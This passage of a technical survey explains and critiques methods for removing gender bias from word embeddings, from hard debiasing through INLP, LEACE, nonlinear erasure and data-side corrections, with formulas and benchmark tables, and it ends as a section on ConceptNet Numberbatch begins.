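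A second step, "equalize", deals with this. For a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", it takes the average of the two vectors and removes the gender component, which gives a vector ν. The new vectors are

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g  and  ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The square root makes both vectors length 1. They now differ only along g, and a neutralized word has no component along g, so its dot product with either one is w · ν. "Babysit" is then exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". But "grandfather" also loses its special connection with regulations.

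Equalizing can also give the female sign to the wrong word in a pair, because it assigns that sign to whichever word starts further towards the female side. In the Google News vectors, "husbands" leans more female than "wives" (0.26 against 0.08, where positive means female), probably because people mostly mention husbands when writing about women. Responsibly's table shows that equalizing moved "husbands" to 0.40 and "wives" to −0.40, which put "wives" on the male side. The same happened to "ex_girlfriend" and "ex_boyfriend". Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of analogies after debiasing includes "she is to husbands as he is to wives". Seven of the ten crowdworkers who judged this analogy rated it appropriate, perhaps because they read it as a statement about who marries whom.

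The 2016 paper also offers a gentler version, soft debiasing. It looks for a single linear transformation T of all the vectors that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W contains all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term penalises changes to the dot products between words, and the second penalises any component that neutral words still have along the gender direction. A very large λ would give the same result as neutralizing. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and found that this removed less bias than the hard version.

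### What the 2016 tests found

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their crowdworker test of 150 she–he analogies on the debiased embedding. The share that a majority called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The paper counts five votes out of ten as a majority, but the published votes give these percentages only if the threshold is six. With a threshold of five, the number of stereotyped analogies still falls sharply, from 38 to 13 instead of from 29 to 9.

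The method was almost certain to pass this test, however, because the test could not detect a stereotype that connects two neutralized words. The program scores pairs by how closely their difference matches "she" minus "he". Neutralized words have no gender component, so a pair of them scores zero, and only pairs with at least one exempt word can score higher. All nine pairs that workers still called stereotyped contain an exempt word. They include "hostess" and "bartender", "ballerina" and "dancer", and "maid" and "housekeeper". In Responsibly's rerun, which was set to return 150 analogies, the program ran out of real candidates and began returning pairs like "April" and "June", with scores of about 0.00000003.

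One of the paper's examples has a similar problem. After debiasing, the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ..." changes from "nurse" to "physician". The restriction that Nissim and colleagues criticized rules out "doctor" as an answer, so the change shows only that the nearest allowed word is different.

The researchers also checked whether the embedding had become less useful. Two of their benchmarks compare the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings, and the third consists of ordinary analogies. These are the scores for the smaller vocabulary:

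| Benchmark | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG (word similarity) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS (word similarity) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| MSR (analogies) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

Scores for the full embedding changed just as little, as did benchmark scores in Responsibly's rerun, where direct bias fell from 0.073 to practically zero. By the measures available in 2016, hard debiasing removed the bias with almost no loss in performance.

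There was already a hint that some of the stereotype remained. Before debiasing, the occupations closest to "softball" rather than "football" included "receptionist", "waitress" and "bookkeeper". Afterwards, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the top five, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up. "Bookkeeper" was still in fourth place, even though it was no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

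### Why the grouping survives

A small example shows what deletion leaves behind. Take three invented vectors of length 1, where the first number is gender and negative means female:

- nurse = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- receptionist = (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48)
- captain = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Deleting the first number leaves (0, 0.8, 0), (0, 0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0, 0.8), each of length 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives the neutralized vectors:

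- nurse = (0, 1, 0)
- receptionist = (0, 0.8, 0.6)
- captain = (0, 0, 1)

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse and receptionist | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| nurse and captain | −0.36 | 0 |
| receptionist and captain | 0.02 | 0.60 |

None of the three words leans towards either gender now, so their direct bias is zero. "Captain" has moved much closer to "receptionist". But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still each other's nearest neighbours, because they also share the second number, which the deletion did not change. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean female can guess that "nurse" did too.

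In real embeddings, the grouping changes far less than this. If two words of length 1 have gender components a and b, their cosine after neutralizing is

(cos(w, v) − ab) / ( √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²) )

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average lean of 0.08 among occupations. If two words both lean 0.08 towards women and have a cosine of 0.50, removing the gender direction would lower the cosine to about 0.497. Even with a lean of 0.3 each, it would only fall to 0.45. The benchmarks barely moved because removing one direction out of 300 leaves nearly all similarities between words as they were, whether they reflect meaning or stereotype.

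### Recovering the deleted gender

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed how much gender bias remains in real embeddings after debiasing. They tested hard debiasing and gender-neutral GloVe, a 2018 method that concentrates gender information in one number of each vector during training so that users can drop that number. They first excluded words that are gendered by definition, then used the original embedding to measure how far each remaining word had leaned toward male or female.

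One test took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. Another took 5,000 words, 2,500 from each side, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to predict the original lean of the other 4,000. A third measured the correlation between a word's original lean and the number of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male. If debiasing had removed the information, the first two tests would give about 50% accuracy and the correlations in the third would be near zero.

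| Test | Original word2vec | Hard debiasing | Original GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbours, correlation for the vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours, correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Both methods reduced every figure only slightly. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". This grouping is associative bias, and it can persist even when none of the words leans along the gender direction.

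Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEATs from Caliskan and colleagues, using first names to represent women and men in all three. After hard debiasing, male and female names still differed significantly in their association with career versus family (p rounded to 0), maths versus arts (p = 0.00016), and science versus arts (p = 0.047). With gender-neutral GloVe, all three p-values were below 0.01. Gonen and Goldberg give no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much the associations had weakened.

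Some of what these tests recover may not be stereotype. The most female words in the clustering test included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and the most male ones "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman". A program could separate many of these by topic, since one group is partly about clothes and babies and the other about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned in 2016 that two words which lean the same way often have good reasons to be similar. The high accuracy therefore shows that the original lean can be recovered, but not that every surviving similarity is unfair. The results for professions are better evidence of stereotype, because those words all belong to one topic and the correlation fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

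Even after the gender direction is deleted, a system that learns from examples may still pick up a stereotype from how words are grouped in the embedding. Gonen and Goldberg describe a program that learns to sort résumés from an employer's past decisions. If the employer favoured men, the program can learn to favour résumés containing words typical of men's résumés, and to treat similar words the same way even if they weren't in its training examples. It can do this from the grouping alone, without any information about "he" and "she".

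### Would deleting more help?

If gender doesn't lie along a straight line, a more flexible method might catch what hard debiasing misses. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this with kernel PCA, which can find curved patterns as well as straight ones. They neutralized every word, including "he" and "she", and repeated the tests on word2vec and GloVe.

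The curved versions did no better. Deleting the ordinary straight direction lowered a classifier's accuracy at telling formerly male words from formerly female ones from 97.4% to 70.2% for word2vec and from 97.8% to 75.7% for GloVe. Most of the curved versions came within about two percentage points of these figures, and one left GloVe at 91.4%. These results show that the curves tested were no improvement, which is a narrower claim than Vargas and Cotterell's conclusion that a straight direction is a suitable way to represent gender bias. An accuracy of 70% still means that plenty of information survived both kinds of deletion. It is also well below Gonen and Goldberg's 88.9%, but the two studies prepared the vectors differently, and the gap is hard to explain from what they report.

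Their WEAT results were uneven:

| Test | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 1.16 |
| Maths / arts | 1.00 | −0.54 | 1.16 | 0.14 |
| Science / arts | 1.16 | 0.29 | 1.28 | −1.07 |

The choice of words probably explains much of this. The gender words in the maths and science tests differ mainly along the direction the method deletes, unlike the first names in the career test. A score of −1.07 doesn't mean that GloVe now strongly connects science with women, because a tiny gap can produce a large effect size.

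Another possibility is to delete more than one direction. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed principal components from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, first one at a time and then in increasingly large groups. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for just over 93%.

Such percentages mean little without the number of word pairs, because n pairs can't produce more than n components. With Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, the first ten components account for 100% by definition. Kresin and colleagues don't state how many pairs they used, but their figures imply at least 13. Components are ordered from largest to smallest, and the sixth to tenth together account for about 14%, so the tenth accounts for at most about 3%. The remaining 7% must therefore be spread over at least three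 more components. With 13 pairs, a first component of 48% is far above the roughly 8% that unrelated differences would give, and it is consistent with Responsibly's 53% to 61% for ten pairs.

Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing others made almost no further difference. This result follows partly from how direct bias is measured. If the first component is also the gender direction used for scoring, deleting it must give a score of exactly zero. Kresin and colleagues don't explain how they chose the gender direction.

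WEAT scores fell more slowly as more components were deleted, and sometimes rose again. The pattern differed between embeddings, and removing any single component had little effect. Kresin and colleagues used the plain difference in cosines here, so the quirks of the WEAT effect size can't explain this. They conclude that associative bias is spread over many dimensions, which agrees with what Gonen and Goldberg had found by other means. But their graphs have rescaled axes and they don't list the words in their WEAT, so readers can't tell how large the remaining associations are.

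Further deletions also distorted the embedding. Kresin and colleagues measured how far the average vector moved and how many of each word's nearest neighbours stayed the same. The distance can only grow, because each deletion removes more of the vector. The loss of neighbours is better evidence of damage, although some of it could be an improvement, for example if "nurse" lost "receptionist" as a neighbour. Still, the WEAT scores didn't fall steadily as the neighbours changed, so most of the later deletions seem to have removed ordinary meaning without removing much stereotype.

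### What the deletion does guarantee

Ethayarajh and colleagues published a mathematical argument for the method in 2019. In the idealised word2vec calculation, a word's lean depends only on how its rate near "he" compares with its rate near "she", so a lean of zero means equal rates. The new vector for "nurse" is therefore the one that training would have produced from a text where "nurse" appears at the same rate near "he" as near "she". They proved that this holds for any set of word pairs, and for GloVe as well as word2vec.

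Hard debiasing doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. It deletes only the first component, but the proof requires deleting every direction that the pair differences span, which could be as many as ten for ten pairs. It also scales the vectors to length 1 first, which discards information the proof depends on. The proof also assumes vectors that fit the training text perfectly, which real vectors never do.

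Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" might still be closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman" if that pair differs along a slightly different direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender. Another reason is that a text can treat "he" and "she" equally and still be full of stereotypes. In such a text, "nurse" would appear equally often with both pronouns but keep most of the other words around it, and those words place it near "receptionist".

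Bolukbasi and colleagues motivated their work with an example in which someone searches for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, and two students have web pages that are identical except for the names "John" and "Mary". Terms for computer science are closer to "John" in the original embedding, so a search engine that uses it would rank his page higher. Hard debiasing fixes this case because it equalizes "Mary" and "John", making every neutralized word equally close to both. This guarantee doesn't cover students called Paul and Amy, whose names aren't among the equalized pairs in Responsibly's rerun. Gonen and Goldberg included both names in the sets they tested after debiasing, and the male names were still more closely associated with science, relative to the arts, than the female ones.

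## Do later correction methods remove more?

Some later methods remove more than hard debiasing, and some remove less. The strongest ones from 2020 and 2023 prevent simple classifiers from identifying which words used to lean towards "he" or "she", but more flexible classifiers often still can. Methods from 2025 and 2026 come close to stopping those too, but they also remove some ordinary meaning. Other researchers have tried to delete more selectively, or to change the training so that the embedding never learns the stereotype.

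### Deleting directions until a classifier fails

Hard debiasing deletes a direction that people chose by listing word pairs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which lets a classifier find the directions instead. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, such as whether a word leans male or female. With two groups, the classifier is a vector w, and its decision depends on w · x.
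2. Delete that direction from every word vector: new x = x − (w · x) w / ‖w‖².
3. Train another classifier on the new vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

After step 2, w · x is zero for every word, so the first classifier can no longer tell the words apart. A second one may still succeed, because several directions correlate with gender. Suppose words leaning male also tend to score high on a direction related to sport. Deleting the direction between "he" and "she" leaves the sport direction in place, and the next classifier finds it. INLP then deletes the sport direction too, whether its link with gender reflects a stereotype or just a topic.

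Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding and picked the 7,500 that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she", and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the male and female words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten directions taken from Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs left it at 80.7%. This comparison may overstate INLP's advantage a little, because its classifiers sorted words into three classes and could use up to three directions each, so ten rounds may have deleted more than ten directions.

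When the researchers sorted the vectors into two clusters, the clusters' overlap with the old gender groups also fell, from 100% to 0.31%. Three WEATs that were still significant after hard debiasing were no longer significant, with p-values between 0.30 and 0.86.

But a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered the original lean of 85.0% of the words. The neighbours of occupations also changed much less than the clusters. The correlation between an occupation's original lean and the make-up of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of the remaining correlation is harmless, because a word like "chemist" should stay close to other scientific words whichever way they used to lean.

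### How many directions have to go?

Thirty-five rounds turn out to be more than a linear classifier requires. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear concept erasure depends only on the average vector of each group:

no linear classifier beats the best constant guess ⇔ every group has the same average vector

"Beats" here means having a lower expected loss, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the one logistic regression uses. A loss is convex if the average of the penalties for several scores is never smaller than the penalty for their average.

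The proof uses the score w · x + b that a linear classifier gives a word with vector x. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score, which is w · (average vector) + b. If the groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, and predicting that score for every word gives a loss no higher than the classifier's. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, some direction in the vector space is correlated with the attribute, and a classifier can use it to lower its loss.

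LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal in one step. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their average vectors, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

new x = x − δ × [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ] / [ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ]

Every vector moves along the same line δ, and the fraction determines how far. The average of each group moves exactly to μ, so both groups end up with the same average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that no other affine map (a linear map plus a shift) that makes the averages equal changes the vectors less, measured by average squared distance.

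*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found in experiments that a single projection, removing the direction between the two groups' averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also disturbed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP got better WEAT scores, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

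In both studies, INLP also unexpectedly made similarities between word vectors agree better with people's ratings. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test, the correlation on the SimLex-999 benchmark rose from 0.373 to 0.489. A benchmark score can evidently improve while a method deletes dozens of directions, so it is a poor guide to how much information the vectors have lost.

### Why a nonlinear classifier can still succeed

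Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Take four invented vectors:

- formerly male words: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- formerly female words: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

The male and female words' vectors both average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves them unchanged. But multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for each male word and −1 for each female word, so a classifier that uses this product can label all four words correctly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) has a similar example, in which a curved boundary separates two groups of two points after LEACE.

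Even after perfect linear erasure, a linear classifier can sometimes beat a constant guess on accuracy, because the theorem is about loss. For the same four vectors, the linear rule "male if the two numbers add up to more than 1" gets three of the four words right, while a constant guess gets two. The theorem allows this because (−1, −1) is far on the wrong side of the line, and the penalty for that outweighs the gains on the other words.

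In real embeddings, the best evidence that gender information remains after INLP is the neural network that correctly classified 85.0% of the words by gender. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried a support vector machine with a curved boundary, the kind of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, and it did no better than chance on the same vectors. That result alone would have suggested that the gender information was gone.

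Erasure that works across a whole dataset can also fail within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier might be unable to tell men's biographies from women's across all professions but still tell them apart among nurses. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

One variant of LEACE uses each item's true group to decide how to move its vector. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns in *oracle leace* that this can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a measurement takes only whole numbers, and the groups average 2 and 2.5. Shifting one group by 0.5 makes the averages equal, but every value in that group now ends in .5, so a nonlinear classifier can tell the groups apart.

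### Matching whole distributions

To stop nonlinear classifiers, a method has to make the groups alike in every respect, not just on average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a method called LEOPARD, which looks for a lower-dimensional space in which the two groups overlap. It measures the remaining difference with

MMD² = average k(m, m′) + average k(f, f′) − 2 × average k(m, f)

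Here m and m′ are vectors of male words, f and f′ are vectors of female words, and k is a closeness score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. The result is positive if words are closer to their own group than to the other. With the right k, the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training adjusts the space to minimize the result, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

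LEOPARD worked best when LEACE went first and removed the difference in averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared this combination with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, on the same GloVe words:

| Method | Gender recovered (chance: 50%) | Neighbours kept (chance: 0.50) | Agreement with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
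| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

By this test, almost no gender information remained, but the vectors also changed considerably in other ways. They occupy only 125 dimensions, compared with 300 for standard GloVe vectors. The third column shows what share of the nearest half of the vocabulary stayed the same for each word. A random reshuffle would score about 0.5 and no change would score 1, so 0.76 is only about halfway between them. These projections also apply to every word, so unless someone exempts "queen", it loses its gender information along with "nurse".

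Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, give reason to doubt some of the near-chance results. They applied each method to contextual vectors for biographies and tweets, then tried to recover gender, or a dialect label used as a stand-in for race, with several nonlinear classifiers. They reported the most successful classifier, which still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance against the best earlier method. On biographies represented by BERT, Saillenfest and Lemberger had reported only about 3 points above chance for KRaM, but Akbari and colleagues found at least 8 for every earlier method they tested, including KRaM. Their wider choice of classifiers is a likely reason for the difference. They did not test LEOPARD, so it's unclear how well its results would hold up.

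Their own method, Obliviator, did bring the attackers down to about chance. In each round, it trains a neural network to reduce the statistical dependence between the vectors and the unwanted attribute, then rearranges the result so that useful information is easier to preserve in the next round. Its measure of dependence is zero only if the two are fully independent, but Obliviator can only make the measure small on a sample, so a better attacker might still recover some information about the attribute.

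How much useful information survives depends partly on the data. Saillenfest and Lemberger removed gender information from BERT vectors of people's biographies and tested how well a classifier could predict their occupations. When accuracy in predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% expected by chance, accuracy in predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. A gentler setting left gender accuracy at 55.9% and occupation accuracy at 65.5%. Some loss is unavoidable in this data because women and men are unevenly spread across occupations, so an occupation is itself a clue to gender.

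Akbari and colleagues removed gender from the vectors of a newer DeepSeek language model with only a mild loss of accuracy on occupations, using occupation labels to guide the erasure. They conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model mixes gender with occupation. Unbalanced data made such losses worse. When they changed a set of tweets so that one dialect supplied 80% of the happy ones, erasing the dialect removed more of the information about mood.

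### Choosing more carefully what to remove

Another group of methods is based on the idea that hard debiasing deletes the wrong thing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Double-Hard Debias* that word frequency can distort the gender direction. Their method removes frequency effects from the embedding before finding and deleting that direction. They report that it reduced gender bias significantly more than earlier approaches and preserved the meaning of the vectors.

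Yang and Feng (2020), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, don't use a gender direction at all. They assume that words like "mother" and "king" share gender information with words like "nurse", but little else. Whatever one can predict about "nurse" from the gendered words must then be gender, and the method subtracts it. If D is a matrix of 446 gendered word vectors and N a matrix of all the others, with one word per column, the steps are:

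1. W = (DᵀD + αI)⁻¹ DᵀN
2. predicted gender information = DW
3. new N = N − DW

The number α limits how closely the prediction can fit. Without this limit, the 446 gendered vectors could probably reproduce "nurse" exactly, because they outnumber the dimensions of a typical embedding, and the subtraction would leave nothing. With it, the method shrinks a word's vector more along directions where the gendered vectors have larger components. If the squares of those components add up to s along a direction, the share of the word's component that remains is α / (s + α). Yang and Feng set α to 60, so half remains where s = 60 and a tenth where s = 540.

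The causal assumption has a weakness because the formula doesn't compare male words with female ones. "Mother" and "father" both point towards family, so the method also shrinks the family direction, even though the two words don't differ along it.

The correction changes which words are close together. Before it, "nanny" had fewer than 10 male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours, and "warden" had around 90. Afterwards, both had about 60.

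Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, worried about the opposite mistake, which is removing gender where it belongs. A shop's recommender, for instance, may need to know that people associate "bikini" with women. They sorted example words into four lists: 223 feminine, 223 masculine, 1,031 neutral and 166 stereotyped occupations. A neural network then learned new vectors that had to meet several goals at once:

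total loss = λ₁ × (lost femininity) + λ₂ × (lost masculinity) + λ₃ × (gender lean of neutral and stereotyped words) + λ₄ × (difference from the original vectors)

The best weights were 0.0001 for each of the first three terms and 1 for the last. The terms have different scales, so the weights alone don't show how much each goal counted, but training may have put little pressure on the network to change the vectors. In a test that required picking a pair like "waiter" and "waitress" from four pairs, the program chose a stereotyped pair such as "doctor" and "nurse" 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for ordinary GloVe and 9.5% after hard debiasing.

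All these methods require someone to decide in advance which bias to look for. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, tried to avoid this by using dictionary definitions as a model of neutral meaning. For each word w, they averaged the vectors of the words in its definition, giving less weight to common words, to get a definition vector. With that vector scaled to length 1 and called s, the part of the word that its definition doesn't explain is

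φ = w − (w · s) s

Kaneko and Bollegala use dictionary definitions to reduce bias in word embeddings. They train a neural network to produce a new vector for each word that preserves the information in the original vector, resembles the vector for the word's definition, and is at a right angle to the part of the original that the definition doesn't account for. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card. They report that the method reduced bias in word2vec, GloVe and fastText and preserved useful meaning.

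The approach has two problems, even if the dictionary is fair. First, the definition vectors are averages of the original word vectors, so if a definition of "nurse" mentions caring for the young, its vector will include any link between "caring" and women. Second, φ contains everything a definition leaves out, not just prejudice. If a definition of "nurse" doesn't mention hospitals, the association with "hospital" counts as something to remove.

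### Changing the text or the training

The remaining methods train a new embedding on the text. Gender-neutral GloVe adds two goals to GloVe's usual training. One pushes words that are male by definition away from those that are female by definition, within a small part of each vector reserved for gender. The other keeps neutral words at a right angle to the gender direction. The embedding still learns mostly from the same co-occurrence counts, which favor placing "nurse" and "receptionist" close together as much as before.

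Counterfactual data augmentation changes the counts in the training text. A program adds a copy of the text with the gendered words swapped, so "he is a programmer" also appears as "she is a programmer". Suppose "programmer" occurs 300 times near "he" and 50 times near "she". With the copy added, it occurs 350 times near each, and the two pronouns are equally common overall. In the idealised word2vec calculation, the gap between them is then exactly zero. A later version, counterfactual data substitution, swaps words within the text instead of adding a copy.

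Swapping doesn't affect associations between two words that aren't on the list. George, Chew and Needell illustrate this in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* with "handsome" and "engineer". Writers use both words more often about men, so the two appear together more often than "sentimental" and "engineer". Copying "he is a handsome engineer" as "she is a handsome engineer" balances the pronouns, but "handsome" is still next to "engineer" in both sentences.

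Their 2023 method corrects the counts for such pairs before training. Suppose writers call an engineer handsome three times as often when the engineer is a man, and two thirds of the engineers they mention are men. If p is the rate for women, the overall rate is ⅔ × 3p + ⅓ × p = 7p/3. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be ½ × 3p + ½ × p = 2p. The method therefore multiplies the count for "handsome" and "engineer" by 6/7.

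Most sentences don't state anyone's gender, so the program estimates it from the surrounding words. It gives each word a gender score based on how often it occurs near explicitly male and female words, adds up the scores around a pair, and labels the context male, female or neutral. For words a and b, the corrected probability is

P(a, b) = P(b) × Σₓ P(a | b, x) × P(x)

where x runs over the three labels. The correction replaces the mix of contexts in which b occurs with the mix in the whole text. If two thirds of all gendered contexts in the text are male, "engineer" already matches that mix, and its association with "handsome" stays as it is. George and colleagues mention that one could set the male and female shares equal instead, but they preferred the general version because groups of very different sizes may appear at different rates for good reasons.

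The correction also keeps the different rates for men and women, so it removes only the part of the stereotype that comes from the gender mix of engineers. George and colleagues report that their method weakened some but not all indirect stereotypes, with a minor loss of meaning.

Another method gives less weight to the documents that contribute most to a stereotype, instead of editing the counts. Brunet and colleagues' tracing method can find these documents. McGovern's reweighting of Simple English Wikipedia lowered the science and arts score by about a fifth, but a different stereotype would need new weights. Removing a document altogether would also remove whatever else the embedding could learn from it.

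### Results on the same tests

Yang and Feng applied Gonen and Goldberg's tests, which measure how well the original gender lean can still be recovered, to five embeddings. The gender-preserving method is from Kaneko and Bollegala (2019). Lower numbers are better in the first five rows, and higher numbers are better in the last three.

| Test | GloVe | Hard debiasing | Gender-preserving | Causal regression | Gender-neutral GloVe |
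|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, accuracy | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 99.8% | 90.7% | 99.8% | 90.6% | 98.2% |
| Neighbours, correlation for the vocabulary | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.770 | 0.642 | 0.734 |
| Neighbours, correlation for professions | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.810 | 0.680 | 0.793 |
| Significant WEATs, out of three | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Word similarity (WordSim-353) | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.629 |
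| Word similarity (SimLex-999) | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.339 | 0.397 | 0.370 |
| Gendered pairs not used in training | 57.5% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 10.0% | 75.0% |

Hard debiasing is the oldest correction in the table, but it does better than the gender-preserving method and gender-neutral GloVe on all five measures of remaining bias. Causal regression does slightly better than hard debiasing on neighbours but much worse on clustering. After any of the four corrections, a classifier can still recover the original lean of at least nine words in ten.

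The last row shows that causal regression also removed gender from words that are gendered by definition. The task is to pick the pair that is gendered by definition from four choices, using 40 questions built around two pairs that the newer methods had not seen in training. Causal regression got 10% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it treats every word missing from its list as neutral. On the full set of 440 questions, most of which use listed words, it got 86% right.

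Its better similarity scores are welcome but should be read with some caution, because the benchmarks contain stereotypes of their own. In one of them, people rated "sexy" as more similar to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy", so an embedding can lose points for being less stereotyped. Kaneko and Bollegala, who noticed this problem in 2019, added mirrored pairs, such as "baby" and "father" to match "baby" and "mother", and gave them the same ratings as the originals. This changed most scores by only about a point out of 100, so the stereotyped pairs probably don't explain much of the difference between methods.

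The methods also differ in what their users need to have:

| Method | Needs the training text? | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, LEACE and LEOPARD | no | examples labelled by group |
| Double-hard debiasing | no | gendered words |
| Causal regression | no | a complete list of gendered words |
| Gender-preserving method | no | four word lists |
| Dictionary method | no | a dictionary |
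| Gender-neutral GloVe | yes | lists of male and female words |
| Counterfactual augmentation | yes | pairs of words to swap |
| Correcting counts for indirect bias | yes | words that mark gender and words to neutralise |
| Reweighting documents | yes | the word lists of a bias test |

Methods that need the text also require training a new embedding, so someone who has only the finished vectors cannot use them. Among the others, LEACE needs a single calculation, while INLP trains a new classifier in every round and LEOPARD has to search for its projection. All the methods except the dictionary method correct only the attribute that someone has specified, so after any of the gender corrections, "Mexican" could still be about as close to "illegal" as before.

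## How has ConceptNet been cleaned, and did it work?

ConceptNet's developers cleaned both the graph and the word vectors they built from it, and the vectors improved more. A program that judges whether text is positive or negative treats ethnic and religious groups much more equally when it uses these vectors, called ConceptNet Numberbatch, than when it uses word2vec or GloVe. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from debiasing. The graph still contained crude stereotypes almost two years after the developers deleted some harmful statements. When other researchers filtered it more thoroughly, a model trained on the filtered graph produced more neutral statements but fewer valid ones.

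### How Numberbatch combines text and graph

Numberbatch adjusts word2vec and GloVe vectors by retrofitting, which pulls each word towards its neighbours in the graph. If the neighbours stay where they are, the best new vector for a word is a weighted average:

q = (α q̂ + Σⱼ βⱼ qⱼ) / (α + Σⱼ βⱼ)

Here q̂ is the word's original vector, the qⱼ are its neighbours' vectors, and the weights α and βⱼ set how much each vector counts. The neighbours' vectors also change, so the program repeats the calculation across the whole vocabulary until the vectors settle.

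If a word has three neighbours and all weights equal 1, its original vector makes up only a quarter of the new one. Retrofitting can therefore weaken a stereotype without any debiasing. Suppose GloVe places "Mexican" near "illegal", while the graph links "Mexican" only to "Mexico", "Spanish" and "taco". Retrofitting pulls "Mexican" towards those three words and so probably away from "illegal". If the graph linked "Mexican" to an insult, retrofitting would pull it towards the insult.

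Speer and colleagues use an extended version of retrofitting that also covers words with no vector from text. For such a word α is zero, so its vector is the average of its neighbours' vectors, and some of those neighbours may be words in other languages. Because retrofitting tends to draw all vectors towards highly connected terms such as "person", they subtract the average vector at the end and scale each result to length 1.

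To combine their two sources, they retrofit word2vec and GloVe separately, join each word's two vectors end to end, and compress the result to 300 numbers. The September 2016 version, which had no debiasing step, already did better than word2vec and GloVe on four tests of word relatedness. It also scored 56.1% on a set of analogy questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, compared with 48.6% for word2vec.

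### Debiasing for ethnicity and religion

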